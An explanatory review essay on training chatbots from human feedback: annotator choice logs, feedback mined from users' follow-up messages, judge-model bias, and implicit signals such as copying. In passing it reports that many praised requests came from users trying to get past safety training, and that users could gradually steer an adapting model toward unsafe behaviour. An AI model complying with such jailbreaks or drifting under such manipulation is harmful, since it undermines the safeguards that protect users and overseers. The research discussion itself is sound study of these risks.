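The harm from a position effect depends on how the software arranges the list. If annotators take the top candidate without thinking 30% of the time and otherwise pick the best of the seven, the best candidate in a shuffled list still gets 74% of the selections, and each of the others gets about 4%. The scores stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. If the software instead puts the most probable reply first, the reward model learns to favour probable replies, which are often the dull ones that developers want to avoid. Lu and colleagues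 generate Diamante's candidates by random sampling, so position should mostly add noise unless their interface sorts the list.

An annotator's choice may not show that they prefer it to candidates they didn't read. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) analysed what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person considered, in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

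An annotator who reads three candidates and takes the third is like this shopper. If the third is worth 6 and the unread fifth is worth 8, Lu and colleagues' rule still ranks the third above the fifth. The reward model then learns to give lower scores to whatever made the fifth reply better. Joachims's stricter rule for search results, which ranks a clicked link only above the skipped links that precede it, would avoid this mistake if annotators read from the top down.

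Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that infers what a person values from the path they choose across a grid containing lava. Wrong assumptions about the available paths typically didn't affect the robot's later behaviour. When the robot assumed too many options, it tended to be less certain than it should have been. The results were worst when the robot both included the best path, which the person hadn't considered, and left out paths the person had considered. A choice log can combine these two errors by including candidates the annotator never read and leaving out the reply they thought of but didn't write.

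Freedman and colleagues also proved that such errors cancel out on average if the observer is as likely to assume too few options as too many and the person makes the same choice either way. The first condition fails for Diamante, because counting every displayed candidate as read can only err towards too many. The simulations used ideal choosers on small grids, so they show how the error works but don't measure how common it is among annotators.

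When all seven candidates are poor, the annotator may choose the least bad one, such as a reply of quality 3 over six of quality 2. The preference pairs are then correct, but the demonstration is harmful because the imitation loss trains the model to copy a reply of quality 3 as strongly as one of quality 9. Diamante's annotators can avoid this by rewriting a reply, but only if they are willing to do the work, whereas Nvidia's raters can reject both replies with a single click.

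### Whose preference is it?

Paid annotators don't simply follow their own taste, and developers often don't want them to. Under the guidelines for Nvidia's larger collection, annotators had to penalize replies in an unexpected language, and those judging code had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established styles. An experienced programmer who finds comments distracting might therefore still mark the commented version as better. Diamante's annotators had guidelines and reviewers too, so their choices partly reflect what they expected Baidu to accept.

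This is useful if a developer wants consistent replies that meet a written standard, but it is a mistake to present the result as what people like.

Annotators may also differ from the people who will use the chatbot. Beck and colleagues surveyed many of their workers about AI a week before the task. Workers who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of its supposed errors and were less accurate. Those who hadn't taken the survey behaved much like the workers who liked AI more. If this result holds for tasks other than the study's emissions tables, a developer who recruits annotators in the usual way may get people who accept machine suggestions more readily than the wider public would.

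The person who picks a reply often isn't the person who receives it. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, writers who were given full drafts were more satisfied with the help, and other people rated their replies as more helpful. Convenience for the writer coincided with value to the reader in this case, but that may not hold elsewhere. Diamante has no separate recipient whose judgment could differ from the annotator's.

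Even if every annotator chooses sincerely, combining their choices can produce a ranking that none of them holds. Imagine two equally large groups who value three replies to the owner of the sick cat as follows:

| Reply | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure the owner | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Recommend a remedy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Send the cat to a vet | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

With β = 1, the remedy wins about 57% of the pooled comparisons against each of the other two replies. A reward model trained on these comparisons ranks the remedy first and scores the other two equally, although neither group ranks the replies this way. The remedy may be a sensible compromise for a chatbot that must give everyone the same reply. A chatbot that could tell the groups apart would do better, since it could give each person a reply worth 3 to them.

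With only one annotator per turn, a log can't distinguish such a split from mere carelessness, and more data would cure only the carelessness.

### Explicit ratings have some of the same faults

Explicit ratings have some of these problems too. Raters can skim, be swayed by the order of replies, or favour an answer because it is long. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* therefore checked its human judgements for order effects and for a preference for shorter or longer replies. Raters also follow guidelines and often differ from the eventual users.

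Annotators also disagree with each other a great deal. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, agreement on the raw judgements was 0.489 (weighted kappa), and it rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues discarded outlying judgements, wide disagreements and ties.

In an explicit comparison, choosing either reply takes one click, which is a clear advantage over a choice log. The rater may save effort by reading less, but has no reason to prefer a reply because a better one would take a minute to write. The case for explicit ratings is therefore strongest where replies are long and hard to rewrite, and weaker for small talk.

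### Possible remedies

Shuffling the candidates, as Zhang and colleagues did, is easy, but it doesn't make any individual choice more careful or guarantee that a trained model's scores won't depend on order. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that scores two replies together. On average, the part of its score that came from their order was 1.5 times as large as the part that came from their content. Scoring every pair in both orders and combining the results removes this effect, and the evaluator's accuracy measured this way was 64.7%. Diamante's scorer reads one reply at a time, so the order of the replies can't affect its scores.

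Logged reading time could identify an annotator who clicks before anyone could have read seven replies, but it is much less useful for showing that an annotator was careful. Beck and colleagues found almost no direct correlation between time and accuracy. After they allowed for other factors, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't improve accuracy, but the bonus was small and the workers may already have been doing their best.

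Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge suggestions and another correct them, so that calling something wrong creates no extra work for the judge. They didn't test this. In a dialogue project, one person could mark all seven candidates as unsuitable and pass the turn to a colleague, though this would slow the conversation.

A blind first judgement addresses anchoring more directly. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used this method at the language-learning company Duolingo to label what short sentences reveal about a speaker, such as age or diet. Annotators made their own decisions before anyone considered a model's output, and a senior expert later reviewed some of the disagreements. The researchers chose this order because of the two anchoring studies, but they didn't compare it with the alternative.

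For replies, a blind first judgement would require annotators to write an answer before seeing any candidates, which would lose most of the labour that suggestions save. The candidates may still influence the later edit. The doctors in Chen and colleagues' study wrote their own replies first, and their edited versions still followed the drafts they were shown. A developer would have to keep the first reply as a separate record and would have time to do this only for a sample of turns.

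Explicit ratings of a sample could show how much the effort of writing a reply distorts choices in the rest of the log. Other people would rate the stored candidates and the final reply in random order, without having to write anything. If they rated a candidate 6 and an annotator's own reply 8, but annotators facing that choice sent the candidate 73% of the time, the choice formula with β = 1 would give an effort penalty of 3 for writing. The developer could then correct other choices for that penalty. This requires ratings and choices to share a scale, and raters and annotators to have similar tastes. Lu and colleagues' explicit ratings can't be used this way because they are ratings of the finished chatbot, not of the choices it learned from.

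## Can feedback be extracted from what users say next?

A choice log requires hired annotators and a list of candidate replies. A deployed chatbot usually gives one reply, and then the user writes back. That message often contains a reaction to the reply and, unlike a click, may include a reason. A cat owner who writes "no, he's only a kitten" is rejecting the advice and explaining that it overlooked the cat's age. Users who copy the answer or leave without responding don't explain why. To learn from the users who do respond, a developer has to find their reactions among millions of ordinary messages and then decide what a chatbot should learn from them.

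### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort the feedback in follow-up messages into four negative categories and one positive. One of the researchers labelled the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 instances of feedback. The table gives an invented example of each category, from a user who has asked about a cat that eats its hairballs.

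| What the user does | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "What I want to know is whether eating them is harmful." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "How much of the remedy should he get?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, he eats hairballs. He isn't losing hair." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praises or thanks | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

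The categories of feedback differ in how much they reveal. A correction shows a developer what to change, while "that's wrong" only marks the reply as bad. A request for clarification is milder, since it suggests the reply was broadly right but incomplete. A rephrased request may contain no critical words, so a reader has to compare it with the earlier message to recognize it as feedback.

Users seem to give more feedback than they used to. In a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, earlier researchers found only 11 instances of feedback, even though they marked 48 errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

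The count also depends on how broadly feedback is defined. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. Some came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which people could use for free if they shared their logs. Of the 34 second messages from WildChat users, 30 contained feedback. One example the paper gives is a user asking the chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot. That user may have been dissatisfied, or may have liked the plot and wanted an addition. A broader definition counts more of these ordinary follow-up requests as complaints.

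### How accurately a language model finds it

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to find the feedback. They gave it descriptions of the five categories and told it to quote the exact words that contain feedback and assign each passage a category. A script then discarded any passage that didn't appear in one of the user's messages, which removed feedback that the model had made up.

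On the hand-labelled conversations, Mixtral marked 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the human labels. Its precision (the share of marked passages that were right) was 43%, and its recall (the share of real instances it found) was about 58%. It put only 38 passages in the right category, but it never confused praise with criticism. That is reassuring for a developer who only needs to know whether a reply pleased the user.

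Some of the errors are debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked, received a general answer and then asked whether they could make one on their own computer. Mixtral marked this as a request for clarification, but the annotator read it as a new question. People also disagree about such cases. When a second annotator labelled some of the same conversations, the two agreed on what was feedback with a kappa of only 0.65.

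The method did not work without the categories. When the researchers asked Mixtral only to mark any words that revealed how satisfied the user was, it marked 693 passages, none of which matched a human label. It often chose the user's original request, which came before there was any reply to react to. The researchers also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, hoping to filter out doubtful passages, but Mixtral gave over 96% of the passages a 5.

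Across the whole collection, the method found 173,859 instances of feedback in 115,312 conversations, with about 15 negative instances for every positive one. If its precision was the same as in the test, about 75,000 of these would match a human label.

Liu and colleagues tried to improve on this by adding worked examples to the prompt and using GPT-4o-mini. On their fully labelled conversations, the new prompt raised recall from 27% to 36% but lowered precision from 76% to 61%, compared with the earlier prompt on the same model. A developer with millions of conversations can miss most of the feedback and still collect a lot of it. False positives do more harm, because they enter the training data as complaints that nobody made. Missed feedback could also matter if a model mainly catches blunt complaints and overlooks polite ones.

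### What praise and criticism add to ordinary chat data

The first training experiments show that it is hard to separate the value of feedback from the value of conversation data in general. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 examples that the extraction method had marked as praised. For each model, an annotator compared 100 pairs of replies without knowing which version wrote each one, and the fine-tuned versions won 69% to 81.5% of the comparisons.

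However, the versions they beat had only been pre-trained, so almost any chat data might have helped. To check this, the researchers trained the largest model on random replies from the same collection. GPT-4, as judge, preferred that version to the pre-trained one in 75% of comparisons, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised replies. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning to chat, and only a little from selecting replies that users liked.

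Adding criticized replies raised the figure to 79%. For this step the researchers used KTO, a training method that learns from single replies marked as good or bad, without needing pairs. They used only the two categories in which a user points out an error, because they expected those to be the clearest.

The same experiments also gave early evidence that automatic judges can be unreliable. One reward model gave the smallest trained model a win rate of 31%, while the human annotator gave it 69%. The researchers suspected that this reward model had learned mostly from the replies of stronger models.

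### From a complaint to a better reply

A complaint identifies a reply that failed, but a preference pair also needs a better reply. The simplest source is the same conversation, because the chatbot usually tries again after a complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggested pairing the two attempts when a user rephrases a request, which works only if the second attempt is better. Liu and colleagues tested this on exchanges with negative feedback, using a reward model given both the request and the complaint. The model scored the second attempt higher in 58% of cases from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many of the chatbots were weak, and in 74% of cases from WildChat.

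*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the content of the feedback to build the pair. The system identifies and classifies the feedback between turns in logged conversations, then creates preferred and dispreferred replies that reflect what the user wanted. If the owner complained that the advice ignored the cat's age, for instance, the preferred reply should take it into account. Shi and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on the resulting dataset match users' preferences significantly better, both on standard benchmarks and in a checklist-guided evaluation.

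A complaint is less direct evidence of preference than an edit, because the user may never see the reply that the developer later labels as preferred. The user has said what should change, but the new reply may fix that fault and introduce others.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human interaction, a method that combines rewriting with information about the individual user. In the first part, "user-guided rewrites", the user's follow-up message guides a revision of the reply that disappointed them, but the user doesn't write the revision. In the second, a reward model scores replies using a persona, a description of the user drawn from their long-term history with the chatbot.

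With a persona, the reward model can distinguish owners who want reassurance from owners who want to be sent to a vet, instead of averaging the two groups' preferences. Jin and colleagues report clear improvements over strong baselines when measuring results user by user, and they found that follow-up feedback also helped on reasoning tasks. Their experiments used a fixed set of conversations. They expect larger gains from a chatbot that keeps learning while people use it, but haven't shown this.

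*IEvoAgent* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies more on general patterns in user feedback than on individual complaints. Cai and colleagues labelled conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and found that users' feedback depends in consistent ways on the kind of reply they received. Their system estimates the feedback a reply will get from how often similar replies received each kind of feedback. It uses these estimates in KTO training and also adjusts the chatbot's prompt during use. Cai and colleagues report improvements over open models on three benchmarks.

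### Learning from each word in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a language model can often correct its answer after reading the user's complaint, which means it already has the ability to do better. The paper's method, self-distillation, trains the model to respond from the start as it would have if it had seen the complaint. This requires neither a new reply nor a reward model.

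The training uses the reply that the user actually saw. The model reads this reply twice and calculates how probable each token is, given everything before it. On the first reading, it sees only the conversation up to the user's request. On the second, the prompt also contains the follow-up message, with a note that this is a future message to use as a guide. The learning signal for each token is the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

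A(i) = log [ P(token i | conversation, follow-up, earlier tokens) / P(token i | conversation, earlier tokens) ]

A(i) is positive if the follow-up makes a token more probable and negative if it makes the token less probable. Training shifts the token's probability in future replies in the same direction.

In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a "YES or NO" answer. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for only yes or no. Suppose that adding this objection to the model's context raises the probability of "YES" from 0.60 to 0.75 and lowers the probability of continuing with a comma from 0.50 to 0.05. The log-ratios are then 0.22 and −2.30, so training slightly reinforces "YES" and strongly discourages the extra words. A preference pair would instead mark the whole reply as rejected, including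 the correct "YES".

#### Does the method maximize what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the log-ratio. They assume that each reply and follow-up together have a reward, that users are more likely to send follow-ups with a higher reward, and that the model updates its probabilities according to Bayes' rule. The expected log-ratio for a whole reply then equals

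r − log Z

where r is the user's hidden reward for the reply and Z is a normalization term. They conclude that, under these admittedly idealized assumptions, the method implicitly maximizes the user's reward.

The formula doesn't show that better replies receive higher log-ratios, because Z differs from one reply to another. Suppose that one reply deserves 10 more points no matter what the user writes next. Its r and its log Z both rise by 10, so the log-ratio stays the same.

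Bayes' rule could even favor the bad reply: if a bad reply usually draws a complaint, seeing the complaint makes it more probable that the chatbot gave that reply. The method probably works because the model treats the follow-up as an instruction, as the prompt tells it to, and not as evidence about which reply came before. The support for self-distillation therefore has to come from the experiments.

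#### Gains and losses

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of about 3% of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. WildFeedback has roughly 20,000 conversations, and the 14,000 that contained a follow-up message yielded about 50,000 examples. The table gives each model's score before and after training, in percent.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
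|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers a chatbot's reply to a reference reply, with a correction for length. IFEval tests whether replies follow precise instructions. The hard prompts and creative writing tasks come from Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

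Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but lost more than a tenth of its score on hard prompts, which cover mathematics and programming. Kleine Buening and colleagues think that weaker models use the follow-up less reliably. They also tuned the learning rate on Qwen3-4B, which may have contributed to its large gain on AlpacaEval. The Olmo models barely changed on most tests. All four models improved on IFEval, which depends less on a judge model's preferences, but by only 0.2 to 1.3 points.

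Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged replies, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying those replies can't explain the gains. The follow-up messages evidently made otherwise harmful training data mildly helpful.

Selecting conversations with feedback also helped. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a random WildChat sample of the same size instead, its AlpacaEval score fell from 51.9 to 50.7 and its score on hard prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. The drops were small because unrelated follow-ups tend to have little effect. In one example, the user receives a draft email and then asks for the product of 27 and 4. The question contains no information about the email, so the log-ratios stay close to zero.

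The method adapted to individual users much faster, but these users were simulated by language models. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual and simple summaries, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat those of its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. The simulated user was instructed to comment only on its listed preferences, so nearly every follow-up was clear and relevant feedback. The same model played the user and judged the results. Real people complain less consistently, and learning from simulated edits has proved easier than learning from human ones.

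Self-distillation also can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to manipulate the chatbot. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that if a model adapts to its users, they could gradually steer it towards unsafe behaviour.

### The case that feedback is too noisy

Liu and colleagues found follow-up feedback more useful for studying users than for training chatbots. Praise was a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests that led to praise scored 0.18 on an automatic measure of prompt quality, compared with 0.31 for random requests. Many came from users who were trying to get past a model's safety training and praised it when it complied. In both collections, requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average. A chatbot trained to repeat praised replies could therefore learn to comply with such requests.

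Liu and colleagues next tested whether the content of a complaint helps a strong model write a better reply. They took 1,000 exchanges with negative feedback from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies to each original request, one based on the request alone and one based also on the failed reply and the complaint. A reward model then scored both.

The replies that used the complaint won only 48% of the comparisons on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 44% on WildChat, even though the reward model was given the complaint. When it was given only the original request, they won 19% and 9%. These lower rates aren't surprising, because a judge who doesn't know what the user objected to has no reason to reward a reply for fixing it and may see the change as an unrequested addition.

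The first two figures are harder to explain away, but the comparison has a flaw. The model that was given the complaint was also given the failed reply, while the other wrote its reply from scratch. GPT-4o-mini may have kept too much of the weaker chatbot's text, just as human editors keep much of a machine's draft. The test therefore measures the benefit of the complaint combined with any harm from the old reply.

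Training on the new replies gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, using 20,000 conversations in each setting, and had GPT-4 score the models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench contains 80 short two-turn questions written by people. WildBench contains longer and more complex requests from real users. The table shows the results for training data from WildChat.

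| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies marked good or bad (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

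Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, regardless of which requests the researchers chose. Using the user's complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but clearly worse ones on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before the training. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, both models had the same drop on WildBench, and only Vicuna benefited from the complaints on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a chatbot that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. The training data make this plausible, because each example pairs the user's first request with a reply that uses information from a later message. Suppose someone asks what to feed a cat and mentions only afterwards that the cat has kidney disease. A model trained to answer the first question with a kidney diet learns to assume an illness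 that the user hasn't mentioned.

### The case that the judge is at fault

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback improves replies but automatic judges don't detect the improvement. They first tested this on errors they had planted, so that they knew what a correct revision had to fix.

They began with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then altered each answer in four ways, inserting one error each time: swapping cause and effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and would delete every account. Gemini also wrote a short message from an imaginary user explaining how to fix the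 error. Annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and found that 92% were wrong.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty answer twice, once with the user's message and once without it. Because both revisions started from the same answer, this design avoids the flaw in Liu and colleagues' comparison. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision addressed the problem the user described. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the better one.

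The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The last column of the table covers only the decisive cases, in which the revision with feedback resolved the issue and the revision without it did not.

| Revising model and data | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge prefers the corrected reply in decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
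| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

Feedback raised the share of resolved issues in every setting. (For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper elsewhere reports a similar gain, from 42.7% to 77.9%.) But across all the real complaints, the judge preferred the revisions written without feedback, by 55% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash and by 52% to 35% for Qwen3-8B.

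The planted errors provide the clearest evidence against the judge. When it compared an original answer with a version that contained a planted error but was otherwise almost identical, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, and a more polished answer seems to have made the judge miss the error that remained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classified the changes that Gemini 3 Flash had made in the decisive cases and found that feedback led to more content corrections and fewer style changes.

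They also found that models are worse at judging problems they can't fix alone. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the revision made with feedback was correct. It chose the right one 87.7% of the time for errors it could repair without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to repair. The researchers take this as a sign that feedback supplies something the model lacks. If so, a model that judges its own progress will tend to undervalue the feedback it most needs. The second group of errors may also be harder for any judge. Under either explanation, automatic evaluation would be less reliable for those errors.

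Even vague complaints from the imaginary user, such as "wrong", raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 49.2% to 59.5% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 86.3% to 89.7%. But every answer in this test contained an error, so the complaints were always justified, whereas real users sometimes object to correct answers.

### How far the real complaints support this

The evidence from real complaints is much weaker than the evidence from planted errors. One revision was written with the complaint and the other without it, and a model that was given the complaint then checked whether each revision resolved the issue. This is a fair test for planted errors, because the complaint is about a real mistake, but with real complaints, a revision that follows a mistaken user also counts as a success.

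Human checks confirm the difference. Annotators agreed well with the checking model on planted errors (kappa 0.81), but on real complaints their agreement was not far above chance (kappa 0.24 over 63 examples). Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, but 0.24 is still too low to inspire confidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the measure as only an approximation for real data.

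Random mistakes by the checking model would tend to narrow the gap between 70% and 89%, so the true benefit could be larger. But if the model tends to reward responses for visibly obeying the complaint, that would widen the gap. The low kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common.

The judge's poor results of 34% and 54% depend on the same measure, because the checking model decided which cases were decisive. If it wrongly found that only one revision had resolved the issue, the judge may have been right to prefer the other. The researchers tried having people compare the revisions, but only on a small scale, because the replies were so long and covered so many subjects that the task was too difficult. The 54.6% on planted errors is therefore better evidence that a strong judge can miss a real correction.

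The judge's bias also doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise replies and didn't train any, though they expect their findings to carry over to training. Liu and colleagues did train models, and used GPT-4 to score them on two benchmarks. Compared with models trained on fresh replies to the same kind of request, models trained with complaints scored higher on MT-Bench in three of four comparisons and lower on WildBench in all four. A general bias against feedback would have lowered their scores on both benchmarks.

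A better explanation may be that the two groups used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues noticed that many corrections concern only the person who makes them. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each complaint contained a lesson for everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% did. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's classifications in a sample of 165. The experiment with real complaints used only these general ones.

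Liu and colleagues applied no such filter. If a similar share of their complaints was personal, about half of the rewritten replies trained a general chatbot to assume things that only one user wanted, which could explain the drop on WildBench. Repeating their training with only the general complaints would test this explanation. The personal complaints would still be useful for a chatbot that adapts to each user, as Jin and colleagues' does with personas. The users who complained would be the best judges of the revised replies, since they know what they wanted, but neither research team could ask them.

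## What can be inferred from clicks, copying, reading and silence?

When a user copies a chatbot's reply, they probably liked it. When they don't copy it, they may have disliked it, or they may have liked it but had no use for a copy. The owner of the cat with hairballs, for example, can follow good advice without copying it. Copying data therefore can't identify with certainty any reply that a user disliked, whereas complaints identify at least some failures.

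Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, give the example of medical records. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a patient with no recorded diagnosis may still have it. A survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), gives two explanations for a missing label: the case is truly negative, or it is positive but was never labelled. It is impossible to tell which from the data alone, so every method has to add an assumption.

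### Liking a reply and reacting to it

Propensity is the probability that a person shows any visible reaction to a reply, whether or not they like it. In the simplest model, a user copies a reply only if they like it and are also disposed to copy. Then

P(copy) = p × t

where p is the probability that the user likes the reply and t is the propensity.

Visible reactions such as copying are subject to selection bias, because the replies that get them are not a fair sample of the replies that users like. Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's factual answers and 80% of its small talk. They copy 90% of the factual answers they like, because they need them elsewhere, but only 10% of the small talk they like, so the copy rates are 72% and 8%. A reward model that counts every uncopied reply as disliked would score the factual answers nine times as high, although users like both kinds equally. Even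 a poor factual answer that only 40% of users like would score higher than the small talk, because its copy rate would be 36%.

If the propensity were the same for every reply, a developer could recover p by dividing each copy rate by t. Even without knowing t, they could rank the replies correctly, because dividing every rate by the same number doesn't change their order. The difficulty arises when the propensity varies between replies.

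### How ImplicitRM treats an uncopied reply

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, ImplicitRM, that tries to estimate both factors. The team works at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and several universities, and is separate from the Nvidia group behind HelpSteer3-Preference. The paper uses copying to stand for any positive reaction, such as sharing a reply.

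ImplicitRM assigns each reply to one of four hidden groups, depending on whether the user liked it and whether they were inclined to react. Users copy a reply only if they liked it and were inclined to react. The table shows the probability of each group for a reply that had an 80% chance of being liked but wasn't copied.

| Hidden group | Result | Probability if t = 0.1 | Probability if t = 0.9 |
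|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, disposed to copy | Copy | 0 | 0 |
| Liked, not disposed to copy | No copy | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Disliked, disposed to copy | No copy | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Disliked, not disposed to copy | No copy | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The probabilities that the user liked the reply come from this formula:

P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

With a propensity of 0.1, the estimate after silence is 0.72 / 0.92, or 0.78, barely below the original 0.8, because users rarely copy this kind of reply even when they like it. With a propensity of 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.08 / 0.28, or 0.29, so the missing copy is strong evidence of dislike.

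The developer knows neither p nor t, so ImplicitRM trains one small network to estimate each. Both networks work from the same frozen language model, which converts the request and the reply into a list of numbers. At each step, the method calculates the group probabilities from the current estimates, holds them fixed and adjusts both networks to fit them. A copied reply counts fully as liked. An uncopied reply counts partly as liked and partly as disliked, so in the small-talk example its loss is

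−0.78 × log(estimate of p) − 0.22 × log(1 − estimate of p)

The adjusted networks give new group probabilities, and the cycle repeats. The developer then uses the network that estimates p as the reward model.

### Results with simulated copies

Wang and colleagues simulated which replies a user would copy, rather than recording real copying, and trained reward models on those copies alone. For the simulation, they took three datasets of rated replies and split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked. The ratings were helpfulness scores from HelpSteer, overall scores that GPT-4 had assigned in UltraFeedback, and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF.

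The table compares predictions with the true labels in the test sets. R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The mean error is the average distance between prediction and label, so lower is better. ImplicitRM was compared with 15 other methods, and the best of these differed between columns and datasets.

| Dataset | R², uncopied counted as disliked | R², best rival | R², ImplicitRM | Mean error, best rival | Mean error, ImplicitRM |
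|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 | 0.262 | 0.292 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 | 0.168 | 0.196 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.116 | 0.105 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets. It also had the lowest root mean squared error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Its mean error was the lowest only on PKU-SafeRLHF, while four other methods did better on HelpSteer and two on UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's advantage over the method that counts every uncopied reply as disliked was greatest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when simulated users copied 10% of the replies they liked, and 0.10 when they copied 90%.

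Wang and colleagues also tested their method without each of its two parts, estimating propensity and allowing for hidden positives. On HelpSteer, R² fell from 0.31 to 0.24 without one part and to 0.22 without the other, so both seem to help. It is unclear which matters more, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which part was removed in each test.

#### What the simulation leaves out

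As Wang and colleagues describe it, the simulation doesn't contain the kind of selection bias that motivates the method. The researchers first treat every liked reply as copied, then hide a random share of those copies. A liked reply therefore has the same chance of being copied whether it is a fact or a joke, and in this easy case dividing by a constant would be enough. The results are good evidence that ImplicitRM handles missing negatives, but weak evidence that it can distinguish a propensity of 10% for small talk from one of 90% for facts.

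Measuring performance by R² also favours ImplicitRM over the simplest baseline, which counts uncopied replies as disliked. If users copy the same share of liked replies everywhere, this baseline makes every score too low by the same factor. That lowers R², but with enough data it wouldn't change which reply the reward model ranks first.

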